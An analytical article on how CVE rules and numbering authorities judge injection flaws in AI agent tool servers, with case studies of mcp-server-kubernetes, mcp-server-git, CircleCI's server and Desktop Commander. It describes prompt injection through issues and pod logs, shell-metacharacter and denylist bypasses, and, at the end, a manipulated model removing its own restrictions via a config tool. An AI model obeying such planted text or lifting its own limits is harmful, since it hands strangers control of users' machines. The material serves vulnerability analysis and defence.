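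PostgreSQL could face a similar situation. Suppose a website connects to its database as a superuser and has an SQL injection flaw. A visitor could use `COPY ... FROM PROGRAM` to run commands on the database server. Few people would blame PostgreSQL, because both the flaw and the excessive privilege are in the website. A maintainer of `run_command` can blame the application in the same way. But the website's developer can repair the SQL injection, while David C knows of no equivalent repair for a language model.

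Both sides can cite Ray. Maintainers can point to Anyscale's 2023 reply, since a service built to run code gives nothing new to someone already entitled to submit it. Researchers can answer with the flaw that Anyscale later accepted, in which someone who writes a web page, much like someone who writes a malicious issue, can run commands on the victim's computer because the victim's software reads what they wrote. But Ray had a check designed to exclude web pages. A maintainer whose tool was never designed to separate the user's commands from a stranger's can say that no check failed.

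That reply would reward makers for leaving checks out, and it does not always succeed. Ray's default setting has a CVE record even though the authentication in Ray 2.52.0 worked. The complaint was that operators had to switch it on. A researcher could make a similar complaint about an agent that ships with approval prompts turned off, though the report would be against the agent, not the command tool.

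LangChain is the closest precedent for researchers because a model wrote the code and an outsider could influence what it wrote. Its maker also did not accept running arbitrary Python as a feature of a maths component. But both chains were closer to `clone_repo` than to `run_command`. They were meant to solve maths problems, so a request that made them run some other program went beyond their purpose. `LLMMathChain` could still do arithmetic without access to general Python, whereas `run_command` has no narrower job.

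## What do the CVE rules say about intended behaviour?

PostgreSQL's developers and Anyscale each replied that a reported feature worked as intended, but both reports still became public CVE records tagged as disputed. The organisations that assign CVE identifiers all follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). It has no rule specifically on intended behaviour, so maintainers and researchers have to argue from a definition and several rules that each cover part of the problem.

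The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026, and its changes do not apply to existing identifiers or records. The dates in VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025) place the 2019 PostgreSQL record under version 2.0 and the 2023 Ray and LangChain records under version 3.0. Applying version 4.2.0 to those cases shows how a CNA might decide them today, but not whether the original decisions were right.

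### An explicit or implicit policy

The definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, it adds conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". It doesn't make clear whether a case must satisfy both parts. A maintainer of `run_command` will prefer the first part, because the tool has no faulty line of code, and a researcher will prefer the second, because "behaviours" can include a program doing exactly what its author intended.

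An explicit policy is fairly easy to apply. If `run_git` is documented as running only git, a CNA can compare that description with what happened. An implicit policy is unwritten, so people have to infer it from the product's purpose, how it is used, or what a reasonable user would expect. A researcher can infer that only the user may decide what runs on the user's computer, while the maintainer can infer that any valid call may run anything. Both inferences are plausible for a command tool with a one-line description, so the word "implicit" leaves the dispute unresolved.

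Maintainers can leave less room for dispute by writing their policy down. The documents for OpenClaw and mcp-server-for-powershell, for example, state plainly that running commands is intended. But the definition does not rank explicit policies above implicit ones, so a researcher can still argue that a paragraph in a repository does not change what users expect. The rules leave the CNA to judge whether a behaviour violates a security policy or claim.

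### The rules that bear on the dispute

The CVE rules use MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for choices left to the CNA. Most of the relevant rules are recommendations, so two CNAs can decide the same report differently without breaking any rules.

| Rule | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | If a supplier finds a vulnerability in a product, CNAs agree | SHOULD |
| 4.1.2 | Behaviour with no security impact, such as more access for an attacker, is not a vulnerability | SHOULD |
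| 4.1.3 | Insecure default settings are vulnerabilities, including surprising or poorly documented ones | SHOULD |
| 4.1.3.4 | Consistently well-documented and widely known defaults can be exempt | MAY |
| 4.1.6 | Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique is not a vulnerability, with exceptions | SHOULD |
| 4.1.13 | Social and technical changes over time can create new vulnerabilities | MAY |
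| 4.2.3 | The type of technology cannot be the only basis for deciding on an identifier | MUST |
| 4.2.14 | If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the number of identifiers depends on whether a secure way to use it exists | MUST, or SHOULD if the CNA is unsure |
| 4.4.3 | A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort assigns an identifier | SHOULD |

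Rule 4.1.1 recommends that CNAs agree when a supplier, the rulebook's word for whoever makes or maintains a product, calls a behaviour a vulnerability. This nearly settles the matter, but no equivalent rule applies when the supplier calls the behaviour a feature. The supplier has procedural advantages, but its opinion that nothing is wrong carries no special weight in the determination.

Rule 4.1.2 is similar to the test that compares access before and after. It excludes a report that users can run commands on their own laptops, but it does not exclude a report that a stranger can make an agent run commands by posting a public issue, regardless of the tool's purpose.

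The rule on defaults is harder to apply, and according to the rulebook, such decisions may attract more disputes than others. A CNA must make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings, and should consider the documentation, general knowledge and common use cases. It should count defaults that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, but it may exempt those that are well documented and widely known. OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval could fall under either provision. Its maintainers document the choice, which supports an exemption, but a researcher can reply that the default lets a stranger's text lead directly to a command. If approval prompts were on by default and an informed user switched them off, the report should fail, because a CNA should not count well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.

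"Common use cases" can also count against a maintainer whose documentation describes conditions that many users ignore, as happened with Ray. Under version 4.2.0, a CNA should consider both the documentation and actual use.

Researchers can use rule 4.1.13 to argue that a tool was acceptable when it was written but no longer is. The rulebook's examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made insecure and plain-text protocols that people used to tolerate. Similarly, a tool that runs any command was reasonable to offer when a person typed the commands, but it may be less reasonable when they come from a model that reads strangers' text. The rule permits a CNA to accept this argument but doesn't require it to.

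Under the stricter rule 4.2.3, a CNA can neither refuse a report nor assign an identifier merely because the report involves a language model. A maintainer who blames "a limitation of the model" therefore needs another reason to refuse a report, for example that none of the tool's own restrictions failed.

If the CNA is still undecided, rule 4.4.3 favours the researcher. Its stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss what the rulebook calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue. An identifier assigned under this rule is not strong evidence that the CNA rejected the maintainer's view.

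### Applying the rules to the three kinds of tool

Under the rules, the careless `clone_repo` would probably qualify for a CVE identifier. The semicolon exposes a weakness in the product and a stranger gains access, though the tool was only supposed to clone repositories. The incident may also have involved a prompt injection, but the rules treat vulnerabilities as separate if each can be fixed independently. The developer can fix the string passed to the shell without changing the model, so the server's flaw can have its own identifier. Any report that remains after that fix would concern the agent, and the researcher would have to show that cloning an unwanted repository has a security impact.

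`run_git` also gets a CVE identifier if a semicolon in the input lets another command run, because the input bypassed an explicit limit. If git itself starts another program, such as a hook, the CNA must decide whether the documentation's "git only" limit rules that out. If it cannot decide, it should assign an identifier.

With `run_command`, the stranger's gain satisfies rule 4.1.2, but the CNA still has to decide which product is vulnerable. Rule 4.2.14 helps when a CNA has found that an agent is vulnerable because of how it uses a command tool. If the tool can be used securely, the CNA must assign a separate identifier to each known vulnerable implementation. If it cannot, one identifier covers them all. A maintainer who says that users can run the tool safely in a sandbox is therefore also giving a reason to assign identifiers to agents that use it unsafely. The same rule matters in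 the dispute over MCP's STDIO transport.

The result depends on what counts as secure. A sandbox limits the damage but does not stop the model from following an attacker's instructions. An approval prompt lets the user refuse a command, but this helps only if the user reads it. The CVE rules do not define a "secure way", so a CNA that demands complete protection and one that accepts a reasonable limit could reach opposite answers.

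Rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs from treating general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability, so a tool server written to attack its users does not qualify. Users who rely on CVE identifiers to screen tool servers will therefore miss those that were malicious from the start. A trusted server that an attacker later alters may qualify under rule 4.1.8.

### Is a command denylist a boundary?

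A denylist is a list of commands a tool refuses to run. Suppose the developer of `run_command` adds one that blocks `echo`. The stranger changes the issue to ask for `printf hello`, which prints the same word, and the tool runs it. The researcher reports a bypass, and the maintainer replies that nobody could list every way to print a word.

Rule 4.1.6 seems to support the maintainer. A shell offers several ways to do most things, so a list of forbidden commands will have gaps. Classifiers that look for injected text are also imperfect, so getting a message past one should not count as a vulnerability by itself.

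The rule allows exceptions. A bypass can count as a vulnerability if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective", and a researcher could say that of any denylist placed in front of a full shell. Oddly, this argument makes the case for an identifier stronger when the denylist is worse. A bypass can also count if the implementation has a specific vulnerability, which is easier to judge. For example, if the tool checks only the first word of its input, `git status; echo hello` gets past a list that includes `echo`. The developer can fix that check without thinking of every possible command.

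Whether bypassing a denylist counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the developer promised. If the documentation says the tool cannot delete files, a user may reasonably give it to an agent for that reason. The tool is then a restricted command tool, and a bypass violates an explicit policy, even if a denylist was a poor way to enforce it. If the documentation describes the denylist as a guard against accidents, a bypass only lets the caller do what the tool already allowed in other ways.

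Some developers may have the client use a list to decide which commands need the user's approval. Bypassing that list removes the user's chance to refuse, so the list is part of the boundary between the stranger and the shell. Allowlists are a simpler case, because the developer has named everything the tool may run and any other command breaks the stated limit.

CVE-2023-44467 is a precedent in the researcher's favour. It covers a way around the check that LangChain added to `PALChain`. But the CNA assigned it under older rules, and `PALChain` was meant to solve maths problems, not to run whatever a caller wanted.

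### Where prompt injection fits among the weakness classes

A CVE record must also state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a class from CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses. The class helps show which piece of software has the fault, but it does not establish that a vulnerability exists.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The CWE catalogue places it under CWE-77, the general class for command injection, along with CWE-78 for operating-system commands and CWE-88 for argument injection.

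CWE-78 and CWE-88 cover programs that pass badly separated data to a shell or another utility, while CWE-1427 covers applications that pass such data to a model. Neither `clone_repo` nor `run_command` builds a prompt, so CWE-1427 does not describe a fault in either. The careless version of `clone_repo` fits CWE-78, and the version that passes its arguments as a list but accepts options fits CWE-88.

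An ordinary shell flaw keeps this classification even when a model wrote the argument. Robust Intelligence's *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security through the Common Weakness Enumeration* mentions a CWE catalogue example in which someone manipulates AI output to inject a command. The company helped lead CWE's AI working group.

The remedies for shell injection and prompt injection also differ. "Neutralization" in CWE's titles means making outside data harmless before another component interprets it. For a shell, a developer can do this by passing arguments separately. But CWE-1427 says a model often has no way to recognise malicious language, and David C likewise holds that prompts have no equivalent of a parameterised query. CWE-1427's title therefore suggests a fix that developers may be unable to make completely.

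CWE-1427 may not be the right class for the stranger's issue. Under its mapping guidance, a CNA might need another class when the main problem is a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records referred to CWE-1427, and they cover different problems. In one, logged-in users could make the chat assistant in a product called REMS reveal its hidden instructions, but no command runs. In another, which concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, VulDB added CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. CWE-349 describes mixing a stranger's text with a user's request more directly than CWE-1427 does.

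Amazon's Strands Agents Tools includes a tool that runs Python code after asking a person for consent. According to a record that GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists for August 2026, a crafted prompt could skip the consent step by passing an option through a second tool. The description begins with CWE-1427's phrase about neutralising input to a model, which can hide the more useful detail that a model could set an option that turned off the check. Although the tool exists to run code, the flaw still received an identifier because a limit around the tool failed.

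### Who gets to decide

The CNA with the most appropriate scope has a right of first refusal, meaning that others must contact it first and let it decide whether to assign an identifier. This CNA is often the supplier, so a maintainer can be the first to judge a report against their own product.

Organisations called Roots oversee groups of CNAs. Above them are Top-Level Roots, which include MITRE and the US agency CISA. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public:

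- **If the flaw is not public** and the CNA finds no vulnerability, the person who asked for an identifier must use the dispute process.
- **If the flaw is public** and the CNA declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a Root must make its own determination. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

If a CNA announces in advance that it will not assign identifiers for some kind of public flaw, that counts as declining to assign them. A policy that excludes prompt injection can therefore save the supplier some work, but a Root can still look at the case.

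Many small projects have no CNA of their own, and MITRE serves as their CNA of last resort. MITRE (2026) prefers that the supplier request the identifier. If the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached, MITRE accepts a request from the researcher if it considers the claim unique and valid under the CNA rules. A maintainer therefore can't block an identifier just by closing a report as "wontfix". MITRE checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical" and publishes a record only once the vulnerability is public.

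MITRE can also assign an identifier within another CNA's scope if someone validly disputes that CNA's refusal to assign one. It handles these disputes alongside all other pending requests, without priority.

Two recent disputes had opposite results. daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* describes a report against curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl mistakenly accepted some security certificates for web addresses that began with a dot. The developers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE identifier, because an attack needed a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed, and MITRE contacted the project in February 2026. It asked for the project's reasons again in May and June, then agreed with the project on 24 June. MITRE's verdict quoted curl's view that an attack required a local attacker who already had privileges, which is close to Chen's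 airtight hatchway argument.

In the other case, which the CVE Board (2026) discussed in January, a vendor's CNA did not at first regard a reported flaw as a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher, raised the dispute with MITRE, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes do not identify the companies or the flaw, so they show that a record can be published after a vendor refuses, but not which argument led to that outcome.

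According to the minutes, board members also thought that the 72 hours for assigning an identifier should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, contrary to a common understanding of the deadline. Under the rulebook that followed in August, the 72 hours start when a Root learns of the first refusal, and the Root has that long to direct an assignment if it finds a vulnerability. That leaves little time for a long argument about whether a feature is a flaw, and the curl dispute took more than four months.

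### What the disputed tag settles

A supplier who thinks a published record is wrong can contest it. Under the dispute policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted in September 2022, the supplier first sent written reasons to the responsible CNA. The CNA had three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. The supplier could then appeal to a Root, then a Top-Level Root and finally the Council of Roots, which could decline to take the case.

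In that policy's example, MITRE might publish a record based on a researcher's claim, and the maintainer might reply that the technology was "behaving as intended". If neither side could prove its view, the maintainer could dispute the record. Under the policy, a patch also did not prove that a vulnerability existed, so maintainers could harden a tool while denying that it had a flaw. Anyscale took that position when it added authentication to Ray.

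A second version replaced the policy on 2 July 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) said many people had found the process complex and opaque, and promised clearer guidelines and definitions.

The disputed tag leaves a record public and adds an explanation of the disagreement, whereas rejection withdraws the identifier. In the notes to its podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*, the CVE Program says that a disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite. The PostgreSQL record has been public for more than seven years, so the tag is not a sign that a decision is coming.

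Tod Beardsley, a security researcher and CVE Board member, counted these outcomes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). On 7 January 2026 he ran a script over the change history of the public CVE list on GitHub, because the current version of a record does not show its earlier states. He sorted the records by the year in their identifiers:

| Year in the identifier | Total records | Disputed when he ran the script | Rejected after a dispute |
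|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

About 0.3% of the 2025 records were disputed. Most disputed records from 2023 and 2025 survived, but a much larger share of those from 2024 did not. Beardsley does not explain the difference, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of what will happen to any one record.

The count of disputed records also does not separate arguments about intended behaviour from arguments about wrong version numbers or missing details. It omits reports that a maintainer closed before anyone requested an identifier. Disputes over command tools could therefore be common even though there are few disputed records.

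People inside the programme disagree about whether the tag should be permanent. At a CVE Board (2025) meeting in October 2025, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users decide based on their circumstances. The following month, a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) complained that disputes "have no nuance" and often stay open forever. The contributor proposed a separate stage for issues that deserve attention but fall short of a CVE. An unrestricted command tool could fit this category well, since users may need a warning even if the tool has no bug to fix.

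### Guidance on prompt injection

CNAs have little official guidance on how to classify prompt injection. The CVE AI Working Group drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features and presented it to the CVE Board on 1 October 2025. According to the minutes, the draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, and was meant to clarify when a problem in an AI system should receive a CVE identifier. The group said that most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models.

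That emphasis would support reports against agents more than reports against the models they use, but it does not settle whether the fault lies in the agent or in the command tool. Board members wanted more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits differ, and had not yet decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by late 2026, so the playbook's draft position is not binding.

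The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on 30 July about using AI to find vulnerabilities. The discussion was mostly about flaws in ordinary software. The summary of survey responses lists "prompt attacks" among new risks but does not cover how to classify them.

Forum participants said more about workload. Some reported at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, along with duplicates and false positives. They also described findings that ignored a product's trust model. Deana O'Meara of the chip company Nvidia said that security files in a project's repository can give AI systems useful context and improve their findings. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, argued that people assessing reports should consider each project's own security policy and scope. Both suggestions would help a maintainer who has explained in writing why a tool runs commands.

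Under heavy workloads, a maintainer may close a valid report because its title resembles many bad ones, or a CNA may publish a researcher's claim without examining who the attacker is or what they could already do. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that CNAs of last resort sometimes have to decide with incomplete technical information, while the suppliers who could help are themselves overloaded.

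The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let large AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products, subject to extra conditions that narrow which flaws qualify. The companies should not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

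Under this condition, a maintainer's documentation matters more than it does under the general rules. A maintainer could say that nobody should connect `run_command` to an agent that reads public issues, and then call every such installation unsupported. Read literally, the condition would also have excluded Ray's missing authentication, which attackers were already exploiting when the CVE record appeared.

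## How were injection reports against tool servers decided?

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, makers of tool servers fixed injection flaws in all three kinds of tool, including one tool that exists to run commands. The maintainers of the Desktop Commander tool server at first declined to fix two reported bypasses, then fixed both in a later release. In fixed-purpose tools, fixes generally removed the extra ability an attacker had gained, but fixes to tools that run any command changed much less.

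### Fixed-purpose tools

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, and administrators control it with a command-line program called kubectl. A tool server named mcp-server-kubernetes lets an agent do the same work through tools with narrow jobs, such as `kubectl_scale`, which changes how many copies of a program are running. GCVE's *GHSA-gjv4-ghm7-q58q* explains that the server passed tool arguments to `execSync`, a Node.js function that runs commands through a shell, so an argument containing `&&` or `|` could start a second command.

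In the advisory's example, an attacker plants instructions in a pod's logs. When the user asks the agent to read the logs, the agent calls a tool with arguments the attacker chose. This flaw, CVE-2025-53355, is the same kind of flaw as in the careless `clone_repo` example, and the maintainer fixed it in version 2.5.0. *CVE-2025-53355*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and notes that the injected command runs with the server's privileges.

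In the same server, the `port_forward` tool was open to injection even though it avoided the shell. The tool, which connects a local network port to a pod, joined its arguments into one string and split the string at the spaces before starting kubectl. A value containing a space therefore became several arguments, which let an attacker add kubectl options. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package*, all the other tools passed kubectl their arguments as a proper list.

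Anthropic's mcp-server-git had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68144. The server offers single git operations such as `git_diff`, which compares versions of files, and `git_checkout`, which switches between them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes how the server passed arguments to git without checking them, so git treated a value beginning with `--output` as an option. In the paper, the attacker either controls the client or influences the arguments through prompt injection. On a local server the client already belongs to the user, so only an attacker using prompt injection gains anything. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17 by sanitising the arguments.

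He and colleagues classify this case as command injection and illustrate it with a semicolon and a second command, but it is described as argument injection in the title of the CVE they cite. The classification affects the fix, because passing the arguments as a list would still have let a caller use git's `--output` option to write the result of a comparison to a file of their choice.

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, received a more serious report in 2026. Its official tool server includes `run_evaluation_tests`, which writes prompt templates to files on CircleCI's machines and runs a test script on them. The `fileName` argument is meant to name one of these files. Pluto Security, which sells security products for AI in the workplace, found that the server pasted this name, unquoted, into a shell script and submitted the script to CircleCI. Text after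 a semicolon in the name would run as a separate command, with access to the build's access token and other secrets.

Pluto Security pointed the published server at a mock version of CircleCI's interface and captured the script that the server submitted, with the extra command intact. It did not run an injected command on CircleCI's machines, but it considered that step certain to work because CircleCI's service runs submitted configurations. CircleCI could have made the maintainer's usual argument that its service exists to run code, but it accepted the report. Being allowed to supply a file name hardly implies permission to run commands.

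Several people could have been the attacker:

- **Anyone who could reach the server over a network.** CircleCI's documentation described a shared setup in which clients needed no credentials and the server used its own token. Pluto Security's severity score of 10.0 applies to this case.
- **The author of a web page.** A second flaw let a page that a developer visited call the tools on a server running on the developer's computer, much as in the Ray flaw that Anyscale accepted.
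- **The author of text that the model reads.** On a local server using the STDIO transport, a build log or an issue could persuade the model to supply a malicious file name. Pluto Security describes this route but did not demonstrate it.

CircleCI released version 0.16.1 on 9 June 2026. It limits file names to letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, puts quotation marks around the name in the script, and requires authentication unless an operator turns it off. It still accepts a name that begins with a hyphen, as in MITRE's `ls` example, but here the name could at most become an option for the test script. Version 0.17.0 closed the web page route on 26 June.

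The two advisories appeared on 22 July, one rated critical and the other high. Neither flaw had a CVE identifier when Pluto Security published its account. A security team tracking only CVE identifiers would have missed a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed and rated critical.

### Restricted tools

The same release of mcp-server-git also fixed a flaw in how the server limits its tools to one repository. The tools are meant to read repositories, but whoever starts the server can restrict them to a single one. The server did not properly check each call's `repo_path` argument against that restriction. As He and colleagues explain, a path such as `../another-repo/.git` could lead the tools to a different repository. Anthropic added the missing check, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-68145.

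The reference filesystem server, an example published by the MCP project, failed in a similar way. Users give it a list of permitted directories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) attributes the flaw to two weaknesses in how the server checked paths. A symlink, which is a file that points to another location, could lead from a permitted directory to a file outside it. The server also used prefix matching, which compares only the beginning of a path, so if a user permitted `/home/ana/work`, it also accepted `/home/ana/work-private`. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the problems, and the maintainers fixed them in version 2025.7.1.

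GitLab describes the flaw only as exposing "unintended files" and names no attacker. But Git can store symlinks, so a stranger could attack by putting one in a repository that the user clones into a permitted directory, and then asking the agent to open the link.

A different Kubernetes server with a similar name, mcp-kubernetes-server, had almost exactly the flaw in the `run_git` example. Operators can start it with `--disable-write` or `--disable-delete` to stop agents from changing the cluster. According to GitLab, the server checked only the first part of a command to decide whether it was a write or a deletion, so an agent could send a harmless `kubectl version`, followed by a semicolon and a command to delete a pod. GitLab listed no patched release and advised operators to disable kubectl in the server or put an allowlist in front of it.

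OSV's *PYSEC-2026-409* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers a related flaw in the same server, CVE-2025-59377. Injected text can run any command on the host, even in read-only mode. An attacker could therefore get more access than kubectl offers, even though the operator had chosen a mode meant to give less than ordinary kubectl access.

In mcp-server-kubernetes, the limit failed without any injection. Operators could restrict which tools clients could use, but any client that knew a restricted tool's name could still call it. GitLab's list of advisories calls the restriction "effectively cosmetic" and gives version 3.6.0 as the fix. The maintainers in these cases didn't need to decide whether running commands or reading files was legitimate in general, because an operator or user had already set a narrower rule.

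### The reference servers' security policy

The Model Context Protocol project keeps mcp-server-git and the filesystem server in one repository of reference servers. In the repository's security policy, the maintainers describe the servers as educational examples that are not ready for production. They say the repository is not "eligible for security vulnerability reporting" and direct researchers to report flaws in the official software development kits elsewhere.

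The reference policy excludes reports regardless of what the tool was designed to do, whereas a maintainer of `run_command` who argues intended behaviour claims that the tool did what it was designed to do. Under the policy, a report of a semicolon flaw in a cloning tool would be excluded, as would a complaint that a shell tool runs commands.

The CVE records for these servers don't fit neatly with the policy. CVE-2025-53109 covers the filesystem server, while CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145 cover mcp-server-git. Anthropic and the other maintainers fixed ordinary programming errors in both servers, and users could upgrade to the fixed versions.

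The argument that these servers are examples has some merit, since a developer who copies sample code into a product takes on responsibility for it. But people do build on these servers. Desktop Commander, according to its README, is built on top of the reference filesystem server. Developers who learn to write tool servers from an example can also copy a faulty path check from it, which is a reason to accept reports about the example even if nobody should run it in production.

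### exec_in_pod: a command tool with a CVE

The `exec_in_pod` tool in mcp-server-kubernetes runs a command inside a pod. It used to accept the command as either a list or a string. It passed a list such as `["ls", "/data"]` directly to Kubernetes, which started `ls` without a shell, but it passed a string to a shell, where semicolons, pipes and redirections worked as they do in a terminal.

In December 2025 the maintainer published an advisory that treats the string form as command injection, and GitHub, as the CNA, assigned CVE-2025-66404. GCVE's *GHSA-WVXP-JP4W-W8WG* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which describes two attackers. The case that the attacker gained anything is much stronger for one than for the other.

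One route is for a person with access to the tool server to send it a malicious command directly. Someone allowed to call `exec_in_pod` can already run commands in the pod, so by the access test this person gains nothing. The advisory's demonstration of this route has the same weakness. The tester enters `id>/tmp/TEST && echo done`, which saves the output of the harmless command `id` to a file and then prints "done". The tool runs the line and the file appears. According to the advisory, the intended command was only `id`, but the tester had typed the whole line into a field meant for commands.

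The other attacker writes text that ends up in a pod's logs. In the advisory's test, one pod logs an instruction to run a command in another pod. The user asks the agent only to fetch the logs, but the agent may then call `exec_in_pod` to run the logged command. This attacker can gain a great deal if they could already write to the log but not run commands. The test does not quite show an attacker with such limited access, because the tester created the logging pod, and creating pods already takes considerable access to the cluster. A more plausible outsider would send a web server a request that the server copies into its log.

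Another flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, CVE-2026-47250, provides better evidence that injection through logs works. It let an attacker make kubectl send the operator's access token to an outside address. GitLab's entry reports that the whole attack chain worked in a test on a live cluster, with injected pod logs and Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the agent.

The maintainer fixed `exec_in_pod` in version 2.9.8 by removing the string form. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-66404*, from a security company, quotes a comment in the new code that shell operators are "intentionally not supported". The change has the following effect in a pod that contains a shell:

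| What the agent sends | Before 2.9.8 | From 2.9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The string `id > /tmp/TEST` | A shell runs it | The tool does not accept it |
| The list `["id"]` | Kubernetes runs `id` | Kubernetes runs `id` |
| The list `["sh", "-c", "id > /tmp/TEST"]` | Kubernetes starts a shell, which runs the line | Kubernetes starts a shell, which runs the line |

A list can still name the shell as the program to start, so a model that obeys the stranger's log entry can run whatever the stranger wants, as long as the stranger phrases the request differently. For the attack that the advisory demonstrates, the fix changes the format of the command more than it limits what the command can do.

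The fix does help in a case that the advisory's tests leave out. Suppose the agent is following the user's instructions and needs to inspect a file whose name it found in a log. No one has persuaded the model to do anything, but if it writes the command as a string, a semicolon in the name has the same effect as in the carelessly written `clone_repo`. Writing the command as a list prevents this.

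The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-kubernetes potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool* (2025), attributes the issue to missing input validation and does not name any limit that the tool broke. Validation is an odd remedy for a tool meant to accept any command. The severity score of 6.4 is also based on an attacker with high privileges, which fits someone with access to the server better than a stranger who writes to a log.

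Researchers can cite this CVE to show that a tool built to run commands can qualify for an identifier. It is a weaker precedent for disputed reports, because the maintainer had already called the behaviour a security issue and the CNA rules recommend agreeing with a supplier who does so. GitHub would have had a harder decision if the maintainer had replied that a shell string was a convenience for users.

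### run_script: a limit implied by a name

CVE-2025-63603 concerns a tool server that analyses datasets. Its `run_script` tool accepts a Python script and passes it to an internal function, `safe_eval()`, which runs it with `exec`. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-63603*, the flaw is that `safe_eval()` does not restrict Python's built-in functions, such as those that open files and import modules. An attacker can therefore submit a script that does anything the server's account can do.

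The attacker in this description is whoever submits a script to a tool built to run scripts. The description mentions no document or web page through which an outsider could influence the script, and no promise to users that scripts would be confined. The strongest hint of a limit is the word "safe" in the function's name, which suggests that the programmer meant to restrict something. But users of `run_script` would not normally see that name, so it is weak evidence of what they expected.

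The fix implied by the record, restricting Python's built-in functions, would also either break ordinary scripts or leave gaps. The `import` statement depends on one of these functions, so removing them all would stop scripts from importing the libraries that data analysis relies on. If the developer left a few in place, attackers could look for a way around the restriction, as they did with LangChain's `PALChain`. A sandbox around the whole server would limit what a malicious script could reach without breaking ordinary ones.

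There is little sign that anyone settled these points before the record appeared. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-63603* (2025) lists MITRE, not the maintainer, as its source. CIRCL's *GHSA-h4jc-wm4j-2vrp* (2025), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that GitHub had not reviewed its own entry and that the entry listed no affected or fixed versions. The severity rating also doesn't match the description, which warns of complete system compromise, because the score of 6.5 is based on only a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability.

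Both command-tool records describe the programming technique in detail but contain little about what the user was promised. For `exec_in_pod`, the maintainer at least identified an outside attacker and provided a new version. The `run_script` record includes neither, so users can learn from it that the tool can run arbitrary Python, but not which safer version to install.

### Desktop Commander: guardrails or boundaries?

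Desktop Commander lets an agent run terminal commands and edit files on the user's computer. Users can list forbidden commands in the `blockedCommands` setting and limit the file tools to certain directories with `allowedDirectories`. Its maintainers and a researcher disagreed about how much security these restrictions were supposed to guarantee.

The researcher, who uses the name crem, submitted several bypasses to VulDB, a vulnerability database and CNA. *Submit #668005* (crem, 2025) reported that blocking `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, did not block `/usr/bin/sudo`, the same program called by its full path. crem argued that this nullified the security control. *Submit #668004* (crem, 2025) describes a symlink inside a permitted directory that leads the file tools to a file outside it.

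VulDB accepted both reports five days later, on 8 October 2025, and included the maintainers' replies in the CVE records. NVD's *CVE-2025-11489 Detail* reproduces the reply about symlinks, in which the maintainers call the restrictions "guardrails for LLMs" that help models stay close to what users want. They say they did not design the restrictions as hardened security boundaries. For users who need security, they recommend Docker, which can run the server in an isolated container.

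The maintainers' reply to the `sudo` report was less careful. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-11490 Detail*, they said that models typically use simple command names, and added, "It's curious why a user would ask the model to bypass restrictions this way." They were picturing a user who set up a list and then tried to get around it, which would gain that user nothing. They did not consider a stranger who plants instructions in an issue, and who has an obvious reason to ask the model to use a command's full path.

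Desktop Commander's maintainers take the same position in its security policy. They write that security is "not currently our top priority" because few users have asked for stronger controls, and they list the known ways around the restrictions, including symlinks and absolute paths. The README describes `blockedCommands` as commands that "cannot be executed", which implies much stronger protection than a guardrail, so users who read only the README miss the policy's warning.

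On the other side, several features listed in the README support the maintainers' description:

- The README warns that terminal commands can reach files outside the permitted directories.
- The server can run Python and Node.js code directly, which gives an agent many ways to do what a blocked command does.
- A tool called `set_config_value` can change both `blockedCommands` and `allowedDirectories`, so a manipulated model could try to remove the restrictions instead of bypassing them.

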